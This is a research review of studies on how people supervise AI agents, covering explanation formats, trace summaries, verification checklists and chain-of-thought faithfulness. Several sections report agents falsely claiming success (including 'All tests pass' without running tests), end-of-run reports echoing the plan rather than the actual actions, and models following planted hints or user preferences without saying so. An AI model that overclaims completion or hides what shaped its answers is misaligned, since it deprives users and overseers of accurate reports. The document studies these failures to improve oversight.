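People are better at rejecting bad advice if the explanation contains a sign of the error and they know the sign. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) set up this situation in a driving simulator. Thirty participants directed a self-driving car through a small city with roadblocks. At every junction, an assistant suggested a direction and explained the suggestion, and the participant decided where to go.

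About 30% of the time, the assistant suggested the opposite of the best direction and gave an explanation that cited an irrelevant consideration, such as the weather. The researchers had trained participants to recognise these flaws, so anyone who saw the weather mentioned could conclude that the suggestion was wrong.

Each explanation was a sentence, a picture of the road with the relevant regions highlighted, or a decision tree (a diagram of yes-or-no conditions leading to the suggestion). Each participant used all three forms over nine drives. Participants followed a smaller share of the wrong suggestions with sentences than with highlighted pictures (p = 0.002). They also liked sentences best. Decision trees took longer to read, but participants were less likely to make several mistakes in a row when using them. Silva and colleagues suggest that a tree makes it easier for people to see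 what they missed the last time.

A follow-up with 60 people tested software that chose the form of explanation for each user. When the software considered only users' preferences, people followed more wrong suggestions than when it also considered the mistakes they had been making (p = 0.02), but they rated the explanations higher during the drives. A company that chose its agent's explanations by counting approving clicks could likewise end up with explanations that users like but that lead them to follow more wrong suggestions.

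These are favourable conditions for a static explanation. The text contained the evidence against the suggestion, and participants knew what to look for. A wrong turn led to a roadblock or a longer route, so they could quickly discover their mistake. By contrast, the sentence "Filled missing values so totals are complete" contains no evidence of an error, and the user may not find out for months that the totals are wrong. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand. No group received suggestions without explanations, so the experiments can rank the three forms but can't show that any of them reduced overreliance compared with the suggestion alone.

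### Taking part and noticing

The experiments with Pista and with editable plans each tested one design. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely they engaged the person. The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often users encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected visible ones. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but users' success at intervening did not improve as much.

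This result is more favourable to plans than that of He and colleagues, though the agents, tasks and measures were different. It also suggests that agreeing on a plan may help an agent avoid problems without making its user better at recognising them. According to Chen and colleagues, whether people stepped in depended both on the controls they had and on whether they could tell, while the agent was working, that a risky moment called for their judgement. An explanation of a risky step does not alert them to such a moment if it reads like the explanation of every other step.

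The most recent experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), supports the same point. In it, 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes had a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed. When the checks missed a defect, participants often missed it too, often while highly confident.

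Many of those who missed a defect had been active. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed it, while others saw evidence of the defect and misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one described long exchanges with an agent made up mostly of replies like "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that the amount of interaction is not in itself evidence of oversight. This is a reason not to treat Pista's results as proof that participation is enough. A log of a user clicking through every step of a spreadsheet would look the same whether or not the user had considered the formula.

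Outside the laboratory, many people don't click through every step. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of how software practitioners supervise agents, found that 30.8% of survey respondents said they review changes step by step, and a further 26.2% said they watch which files the agent reads. Its interviews suggest that an agent's displayed reasoning helps only people who can keep up with it and make sense of it. Most of Cheng and colleagues' interviewees did not expect to monitor an agent in full detail, because doing so would save them little time. Pista waits at each pause until the user moves it on, so an agent like it requires a way of working that fewer than a third of the surveyed practitioners reported.

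## Studies of people reviewing an agent's record afterwards

People who let an agent work alone have to judge the result from its record. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how well people do this in three rounds with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft browsing agent described earlier. Each round had 12 participants. All were employees of a large technology company and had some experience with agents, so they were probably better prepared than most users.

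### Three tasks at once

In the first round, participants ran three tasks at once, so that they would look away from each one and come back to it. They could edit the agent's plan and take over its browser, so these sessions mix live supervision with later review. The researchers then checked whether each participant and the agent had together produced a correct result, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

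| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what annual aquarium passes would save a family | 12 | 10 |

The one failed pizza order is the case described earlier, in which the log listed three items but the cart held two.

In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent had not scrolled to the site's appetizer section, although its heading was visible on the screen. Only one of the ten lists was fully correct. The researchers accepted four others, three because the agent had found reasonable recipes another way and one because the participant saw the error and did not mind it.

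The aquarium task asked how much two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save over four visits. In six runs the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Only two participants noticed this, one after the agent prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

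Many participants looked at the final answer first and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. That would catch an absurd answer, but not a plausible saving based on an estimated ticket price. Even a visible warning did not always lead to a check. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. *Magentic-UI* (2025), the system's technical report, evidently describes the same sessions and adds that two participants used the chat to ask the agent to verify its own work.

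### Three summaries of a finished run

Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried replacing it with something shorter. They made three kinds of summary by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- A citation summary justified the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshots.
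- A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, and the assumptions the agent had made. For a train fare on a Friday, one requirement would be that the search covered only Fridays. For museum passes, one assumption was that the family would not bring guests.

Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier sessions, imagined returning to a finished task and decided whether the answer was correct. They could say yes, no, or that they had too little information. The full trace stayed available next to the summary. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages in the paper, and the times include thinking aloud and writing down a reason.

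| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

The specification looks much better than the flowchart, but the gap on wrong answers amounts to six judgements. If the judgements were independent, the difference of 26 percentage points would have a standard error of 14, so chance could just about explain it. A bigger problem is that each summary came with its own three tasks, so the wrong answers shown with the specification may have been easier to spot.

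The scoring also varied between summaries. "Too little information" counted as a correct verdict for both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other summaries. Participants also went back to the original trace eight times when using the specification, compared with four for the flowchart and two for citations, so some of the specification's advantage may come from the trace itself.

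### Taking a reasonable process as proof

Six of the 12 participants in this round said they accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", and another wrote that they could imagine following a similar process themselves.

It is easy to trust an answer too much when the process behind it looks reasonable, because an unreasonable process is a good reason to doubt an answer. In one task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant correctly rejected the agent's answer after seeing that the flowchart had no step for checking whether a reviewer had children. But finding no such gap is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct, since an agent can follow a sensible plan, open the right page and still read the wrong line.

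How far a reasonable process should reassure anyone depends on how often wrong runs look reasonable too. With C for a correct answer and R for a process that looks reasonable, Bayes' rule gives

P(C | R) = P(R | C) × P(C) / [P(R | C) × P(C) + P(R | not C) × P(not C)].

Suppose that an agent is right 70% of the time, and that its process looks reasonable in 95% of its correct runs and 85% of its wrong ones. Then

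P(C | R) = 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.255) ≈ 0.72.

Reading the whole process raises the user's confidence that the run is correct from 70% to 72%. If only 20% of wrong runs looked reasonable, the same reading would raise it to 92%. These rates are invented, but agents that write well-organised plans are probably closer to the first case, where wrong runs often look reasonable.

People with more expertise take a similar shortcut. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers who oversee coding agents treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

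The mere presence of evidence reassured some participants in the comparison of summaries. One accepted a wrong answer after seeing the kind of information they would have used themselves. Others did not open all the screenshots behind a claim, or thought they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

### A checklist next to the trace

In the last round, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full trace and compared this display with the trace alone. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had met it, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Users could click a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot.

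Twelve new participants each judged four finished runs, two correct and two incorrect, with each display. The agent now ran on GPT-5, a leading model at the time. Participants had about five minutes per run and could use a browser freely. The counts below are calculated from the averages in the paper. Confidence uses the 1-to-7 scale described earlier.

| Measure | Trace alone | Trace with checklist |
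|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) |
| Errors found | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Time taken when finding an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when finding an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants found the same number of errors with the checklist as without it. Accuracy was slightly higher with the checklist only because participants accepted two right answers that people had rejected when they used the trace alone.

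The change in confidence is more worrying. With the trace alone, people who accepted an answer were 1.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so their doubt was some indication of an error. With the checklist, they were about equally confident either way (4.71 and 4.82), so their doubt no longer helped identify errors.

With so few participants, the researchers report effect sizes and confidence intervals. Their measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages, divided by the typical spread of the scores and shrunk slightly because small samples exaggerate it:

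g = J × (M₂ − M₁) / s.

Average confidence when missing an error differs by 1.18 points. Dividing this by the spread s (about 1.34) and multiplying by the correction J (about 0.96) gives g ≈ 0.85, which is large by the convention that 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Effect of the checklist | g | 95% interval |
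|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when finding an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Converted to percentage points, the interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of about 12 to a gain of about 22. The paper correctly says that accuracy did not meaningfully improve in the sessions, but this does not show that such a checklist cannot help.

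Another claim in the abstract is that the design reduced the time people spent finding errors. The average fell by 41 seconds, or 15%, but the interval includes zero, so there may be no true effect.

The interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. It is based on 11 missed errors with each display, and some participants must have missed more than one, so the evidence is weaker than if 22 different people had each missed one. The researchers also looked at several subgroups, and the largest of several effects measured in a small study is usually larger than the true effect. The rise in confidence is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but its size is very uncertain.

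The study's design limits what the accuracy figures can show. Because participants had a browser, many redid the task themselves, which the researchers think may have narrowed the difference in accuracy between the two displays. Every answer also came with a trace, so the experiment measures the effect of the checklist but not of the trace. Zhang and colleagues tested interactive evidence pages instead and also found only a small gain in accuracy on wrong answers, to 67.9%, or two more trials out of 28.

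### When a false claim gets a green tick

Both the hand-made summaries and the checklist marked a requirement as completed whenever the agent's trace recorded it as completed, even where the researchers knew this was false. The choice is realistic, because a program that built checklists from traces alone would do the same. But it meant that participants saw a green tick next to requirements the agent had falsely claimed to complete. Under this rule, the pizza order would have had a tick next to "three items in the cart".

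Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these conspicuous ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. One participant complained that the system seemed "100% confident" whenever it showed a tick. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the checklist display also added highlighting, links, assumptions and a short summary.

This matters more if agents often claim success falsely. *CURA* (2026), which proposes an external alarm for agents that operate a computer, measured how often two agents did so on the same 361 tasks. The stronger agent's claims to have finished a task were correct 80.7% of the time, and the weaker agent's were correct 44.9% of the time. The stronger agent failed 71 tasks but never reported failure, while the weaker one reported failure 142 times.

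The rates are worse on websites altered to make tasks harder. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), six agents that read pages as text had failed in 54% to 85% of the runs they declared complete. One of them submitted a return on a shopping site, received a forged confirmation and stopped without checking the status of the order. These tests were designed to cause errors, so ordinary use should produce fewer false claims. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic now scores its models for false claims of completion, and OpenAI lists overclaimed success among the misbehaviours of its coding agents.

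### Between too much detail and too little

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe how a record with enough detail to expose an error is too long to read, a problem that none of their designs solved. The *Magentic-UI* report notes that many users found long histories overwhelming, even though they could collapse parts of the record.

Shortening the record solves this, but often removes the evidence of execution errors. For example, "Opened the museum's price page and noted the youth price" fairly summarizes both a run in which the agent read the right number and one in which it read the number below. Reviewers cannot tell two such runs apart from the summary, however carefully they read it.

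The specification avoids some of this by starting from the requirements the answer has to meet. But participants found it disorienting because the list did not follow the order of the agent's work. One found the context "very torn apart", and another could not combine the separate items into a decision. The same conflict appears in the rankings. Participants liked the full trace least of the four displays, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking gave it the best average rank.

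The researchers responded by keeping all the detail and guiding people through it. In the controlled test, participants appreciated the guidance, but five still found the amount to verify overwhelming and six found the display hard to learn. Participants often checked the parts that were obviously right or wrong, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. They also had no good way to check for things the agent had not done. All 12 thought the agent had not been thorough enough in at least one task, and one said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

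Coding agents also end their work with a summary. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these summaries with logs of what the agents did in 5,115 real sessions. The summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. But the method matched each claim to at most one action, and a typical session had four claims and 59 actions, so a summary that covered everything important in four sentences would still have scored badly.

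Their other finding is harder to explain by length. When an agent had followed its plan, its report tended to match the log, but the further it had departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead. The comparison covers only the order of broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. This finding makes the reasonable-process error worse, because a reviewer will be reassured when the report agrees with a sensible plan, even though the agreement may be strongest where the agent did something else. In one example from the paper, an agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them.

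### What a better overview can reveal

Some errors do change the structure of a summary. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 regular users of agents. Everyone saw the user's prompt, a list of the agent's progress and the final output in a chat window. In some sessions they also had a graph of the run, where they could view each step's inputs and outputs or rerun the step. They gave the right verdict in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

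| Error | Found in chat | Found with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent did not filter out customer reviews it had already saved | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent took a fictional place in a CV for a European one | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

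The missing sheet showed up in the graph as a missing branch, and participants pointed to it. The fictional place did not change the graph, because the agent reads and assesses a CV in the same steps whether or not the place exists. The numbers for each error are very small, but the pattern makes sense.

Every run in the study contained an error, so the results give only the share of errors that participants found. A participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The study therefore cannot show whether the graph also led people to reject correct work.

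These results are compatible with the Magentic-UI study, in which the flowchart did poorly, because the two studies made different comparisons. Wu and colleagues compared their graph with a chat window that had no full trace, whereas the Magentic-UI study compared its flowchart with other summaries and showed the trace next to it. Wu and colleagues also included errors that a graph can show.

The graph was of little use by itself. Participants reached the wrong verdict in both sessions in which they looked only at the graph, and in nine of the ten in which they looked only at the output. When they compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, they were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Participants chose how to check, so those who compared sources may have been more careful anyway. One participant who did not compare sources had seen three CVs in the folder and three rows in the final sheet,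 and assumed that the agent had done its job.

Finding things in a trace is also easier than judging the result. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. With a clearer display, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%. A clearer display helps people who know what to look up, but in the aquarium task, the user first had to suspect that the youth price was a guess.

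### Correct for whom

All these scores count an answer as either right or wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that this leaves out much of what their participants were doing. Some had their own idea of what was good enough. One noticed that the agent had returned five of six tuna recipes and was happy with five. Others changed the task once they saw the options, adding dishes to the order or asking for a different format. They did not yet have these wishes when they wrote the instruction.

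In the aquarium task, ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed disagreed on how to calculate the answer. One wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one only weekend prices. The researchers counted the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so the ten wrong attempts out of 12 were wrong even by a lenient standard.

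Reviewers still disagree when they have more time and better records. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled runs of phone agents as successes or failures, with video and every screenshot available. Two of them judging the same run agreed 88.4% of the time. Judging an agent's process may be harder still. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that automated judges matched human labels less well on process than on outcome, and attributes this to the process being more subjective.

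Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that people will probably have to keep reviewing agents' work even as models improve. A more capable agent would find the youth price but would still have to make choices the user had not specified. Three participants in the controlled test disagreed with assumptions on the checklist and would have changed them for their own purposes.

The agent's defaults were not based on anything it knew about the user. It consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington State when it looked up prices for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists them all on one page, and that they lived elsewhere when it looked up prices for the Seattle Aquarium, where residents have to tick a box to see theirs. The researchers found a similar pattern in the answer key of the benchmark from which they took many of their tasks. The official answer to a question about shipping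 prices is based on a non-residential address, because selecting a home address would mean ticking a box.

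## Whether the stated reason is what produced the action

In the aquarium task, the agent could have explained that it treated the family as living outside Washington State because the user never mentioned living there. That is true and sounds sensible, but it was also true in the museum task, where the agent assumed the user did live there. The tick box on the aquarium's site is a more likely cause, and a user who read the agent's explanation would not suspect it.

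*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason. A plausible but unfaithful reason may be the worst case, because the judge takes it for the program's real reasoning and the defendant bears the consequences.

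Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. A program could explain its answers by highlighting random nouns and verbs in a text when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the program works. So the studies of people following and reviewing agents, which counted the errors people found, cannot show whether the agents' explanations were faithful.

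Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies the process it describes, so nearly all fail a strict test in some cases. A more useful question is how often, and on which tasks, an explanation is faithful enough to rely on.

### Before the action, after it, or on request

When an agent writes its reasoning before it acts, that text becomes part of the model's input and can affect which action it chooses. But the input also contains the user's instruction, the web page and everything else the agent has read, and any of these can influence the action without appearing in the reasoning. The action may also contradict the reasoning.

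A summary that the agent writes after acting cannot have caused the action. The model composes it from the record, and where the record does not show why the agent acted, the model may supply the most plausible motive. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, observed this when GPT-4 explained the moves of a simulated rescue worker. Some moves fitted two strategies, clearing rubble as soon as it appeared or exploring every room first. Given only the task and the situation, GPT-4 named the right strategy in 14 of 20 ambiguous cases where the worker was clearing rubble, and in none of 20 where it was exploring. GPT-4 tended to assume the worker was rescuing people, whatever the worker was doing.

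The coding agents' reports described earlier, which matched the plan more closely the further the work departed from it, may have a similar cause. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that training may favour coherent stories, or that the model may use the plan as the starting point for its summary, but they cannot tell which from their data.

An answer to a later question is also written after the fact, and here the question is a further influence. A user who asks "did you use zero because the shop was closed?" has handed the model a good reason to agree with. (False answers of this kind come up again in the section on questioning.)

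### Deleting a sentence to see what changes

Researchers can test whether one piece of text led to another by deleting the first and running the model again. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, did this with two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, and then asked people to guess the results. Their procedure has four stages:

1. A model solves a problem, and the researchers split its reasoning into sentences.
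2. They choose one sentence as the target and delete a single earlier sentence, leaving the problem and all the other sentences in place.
3. The model writes the target sentence again from the shortened text, with random variation switched off.
4. A second model rates how similar the new sentence is to the original, from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less means that the sentence changed, and 8 or more means that it stayed the same.

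If the target changed, the deleted sentence counts as a cause of it. With q for the problem, s₁, s₂ and so on for the sentences, and M for the sentence that the model writes next,

s_c → s_t if and only if M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1}) ≉ M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1} without s_c),

where ≉ means "does not have the same meaning as". The deleted sentence cannot be the one directly before the target, because the model would then simply write the deleted sentence again.

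In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly distance. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants chose from four earlier sentences:

- A remarks that James is doing sprints.
- B restates the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres.
- C is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D proposes to understand the components first.

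The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice. Without C, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 such questions. Every question had exactly one correct option and showed the beginning of the changed sentence as a hint. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither taking longer nor having more experience with AI made a detectable difference. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is below chance.

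In the paper, at least half the participants chose the same option on 25 questions. That option was correct 40% of the time according to the main text, and 42% according to the abstract. The main text is probably right, because 40% of 25 is ten questions and no whole number of questions gives 42%. Guessing would get about six of the 25 right, so agreement among participants was a weak sign of being correct.

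The sprint example also shows a weakness in the method: it overlooks reliance on anything the text states twice, and it picks up sensitivity to wording. B contains the 60 metres, but so does the problem, which stayed in place. Deleting B therefore removed no information, and the test would have missed the model's reliance on B even if the model normally took the number from there. C contains no information about James, but deleting it changes what kind of sentence comes next.

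In another question, about the price of some glasses, the target is "Wait, is that right?" and its supposed cause is "Okay, let's see." When that opening was deleted, the model went straight on to the total. A person checking the sum doesn't need to know about this connection. The test also regenerates only one sentence, so it does not show whether the deletion would have changed the final answer.

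All the problems were primary-school arithmetic, and the models solved every one, so they may not have needed much of the text. Levy and colleagues expect similar results on other material but did not test any. Their participants also never had to connect a reason with an action. The experiment is good evidence that people cannot reconstruct how a model's text unfolds sentence by sentence, but much weaker evidence that they misjudge which facts the model used.

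### Planting an influence and looking for it in the reasoning

Another type of experiment avoids this difficulty by adding an influence that the researchers control. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint evidently affected its answer, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

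Anthropic used this method in a 2025 paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when hints changed the models' answers in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions, and 10,276 of their answers switched to the hinted option. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning for 69.7% of those answers, with averages for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

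How often models acknowledged a hint depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a Stanford professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had given the same answer before 35.5% of the time. Larger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge hints than smaller ones.

The higher rates do not show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in the new test. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The scoring method can affect the result as much as the model does. For the same answers, one scoring procedure gave 69.7% and another gave 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B alone, the figures were 68.3% and 98.9%. A faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and scoring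 rule produced it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole approach, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is reasonable, since all explanations leave out some causes. But the hint is the only difference between the two runs, so if a user asks why the model chose this option rather than its earlier one, the answer has to include the hint. By Lipton's Difference Condition, reasoning that omits it does not explain the change, even if every sentence in it describes something the model really used.

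Users of agents often see less than the full reasoning. For a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with that hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

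In more than half the cases, someone who read only the answer would have missed an influence that appeared in the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of 819 answers. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because the search counted ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", which can turn up by accident in thousands of words of reasoning. The models were also asked to select an option, so an answer that left out the hint did not necessarily give a false reason.

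### Influences that arrive through tools

An agent gets much of its information from emails, files and web pages, but most of these experiments put the hint in the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared hints in the user's message with hints in the result of a tool call. They gave 15 openly available models questions with two sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with hints about which side the user favoured. Some hints stated the preference in a summary, and others were raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it.

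The researchers then checked whether the answer took the user's side and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it to the user. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, then the share that follow it silently is

U = F × (1 − V).

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning leaves out the decision in 40% of those, then U = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

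In all 15 models, V was lower when the preference came from a tool than from the user's message, and lower when the model had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. Silent following (U) was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results in every model. Several were very large models from 2026, so the pattern is not confined to old or small systems.

An obvious remedy is to instruct the model to name the source of everything that shapes its answer. This instruction narrowed the difference between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. But four of the seven also followed preferences in user messages without saying so more often than before, so the narrower difference was hardly an improvement in those models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help either.

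A model's answer can match the user's preference by coincidence, and then reasoning that does not mention the preference is accurate. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position when it saw no signs of the user's preference, but they could not eliminate it. The models also gave opinions instead of taking actions, and the researchers had written the tool call for them. Still, agents are often in a similar situation. An agent that has read a user's emails may book the more expensive hotel because of something in them, but give the hotel's location as the reason.

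### Tasks that the model cannot do without the text

A model can be influenced by a hint without writing anything about it. Keeping track of a changing situation without writing anything down is harder, so reasoning text may be more informative on tasks that require it. According to Young's companion paper, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has argued that reasoning can be informative even where it is unfaithful.

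*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports an experiment on two small models working as agents. Each agent had to decide whether to move a file, given paired histories that differed only in whether the file was locked. With their own reasoning, the agents never moved the locked file. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with text written for the unlocked version, one model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and the other in 41 of 104.

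In a harder version, the history gave a starting state for the lock and then reversed it once, so the agent had to work out the current state. These are the results for one of the models:

| Reasoning the agent had | Pairs in which it moved the file while locked | Pairs in which it moved the file while unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 |
| Its own | 4 | 37 |
| Text written for the opposite case | 39 | 4 |

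Without reasoning, the model seems to have acted on the outdated starting state. With the wrong reasoning, it followed that reasoning even though the true history was still in its context. The other model showed the same reversal less clearly, moving the file in 7 and 12 pairs with its own reasoning and in 12 and 7 with the swapped text.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for agents moving through simple grid worlds. When they transplanted the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another and forced the agent to act, the action followed the transplanted text.

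An agent can act on its stated decision even when that decision does not follow from its reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested this with poker, using a simulator that provides a correct action for every decision. The agents' reasoning failed mostly in the step from argument to conclusion. Some errors came from bad estimates and some from borderline cases, but in others an agent stated a rule, estimated the inputs correctly and then drew a conclusion that contradicted the rule. One model, Claude Haiku, erred on the side of caution in 99.5% of these contradictions. Telling the agent to apply its rule mechanically reduced them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Unlike a hidden hint, such a contradiction is visible to a user who has the rule and the numbers and does the calculation.

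These results are compatible with the experiments on hints, because a hint can shape the reasoning, which then shapes the answer. The reasoning may therefore have produced an action and still leave out what shaped the reasoning. This suggests that users have more reason to rely on text that the agent needed to work something out, such as the current state of a lock, than on its account of why it preferred one acceptable option to another. This applies only to the working text itself, since a short note written for the user afterwards played no part in working out the action.

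### Explanations with invented details

The study of the simulated rescue worker also tested the effect of false details in explanations. Its 29 participants watched part of a run, predicted the next move, read an explanation and predicted again. They also marked anything in the explanation that seemed factually wrong or illogical.

The explanations came from a language model that had no access to the program controlling the worker. The researchers built a decision tree that imitated the worker's behaviour and, for each move, gave the language model the rules along the tree's path to that move. With these explanations, the odds of predicting the next move correctly were about four times as high as with no explanation.

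Invented details had no statistically significant effect on participants' predictions. In interviews, some participants said that an explanation did not match the worker's strategy, but still liked it at least as much as the alternative because it might be true of some other strategy. Zhang, Guo and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect inventions, but their data do not firmly establish this. The odds that participants would mark an explanation as false were 1.6 times as high when it contained an invention, but the 95% interval, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from about 0.3 to 10, which is consistent with either no ability to detect inventions or a considerable one.

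Predictions may have been unaffected because the invented details were not the ones that mattered. An explanation can misstate what is in a room and still correctly convey that the worker is exploring. The researchers caution that explanations built this way may not represent the real decision process, and argue that they only need to be faithful enough to be useful. Predicting a simple worker's next move may not require much faithfulness, but a user deciding whether to accept a finished piece of work may depend on the detail that the explanation invented.

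### Reporting success after recording trouble

An agent's final report can contradict what it wrote while working. In the tests of computer-operating agents described earlier, the stronger agent never reported failure, although it had a command for doing so. *CURA* reports that 64 of this agent's 71 failed runs (90%) ended with a claim of success, and that 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. Of the other seven runs, six reached the step limit and one was stopped by a content filter.

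The agent was often more candid in its working text. In one failed run, it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported it as done. In another, it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" before also reporting the task as done. Phrases that signalled trouble or a change of approach appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs (83%), compared with 131 of the 290 successful ones (45%). Failed runs were on average 2.4 times as long, which explains part of this difference. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate deception.

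Claims of success were also less reliable after longer runs. They were correct 88% of the time when the agent finished within ten steps, but only 41% of the time after more than fifty. A user who sees only the final message does not learn how long the run was or how often the agent changed its approach. If the display turns the agent's claim into a green tick, a false claim still appears as a success.

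### Faithful explanations of bad actions

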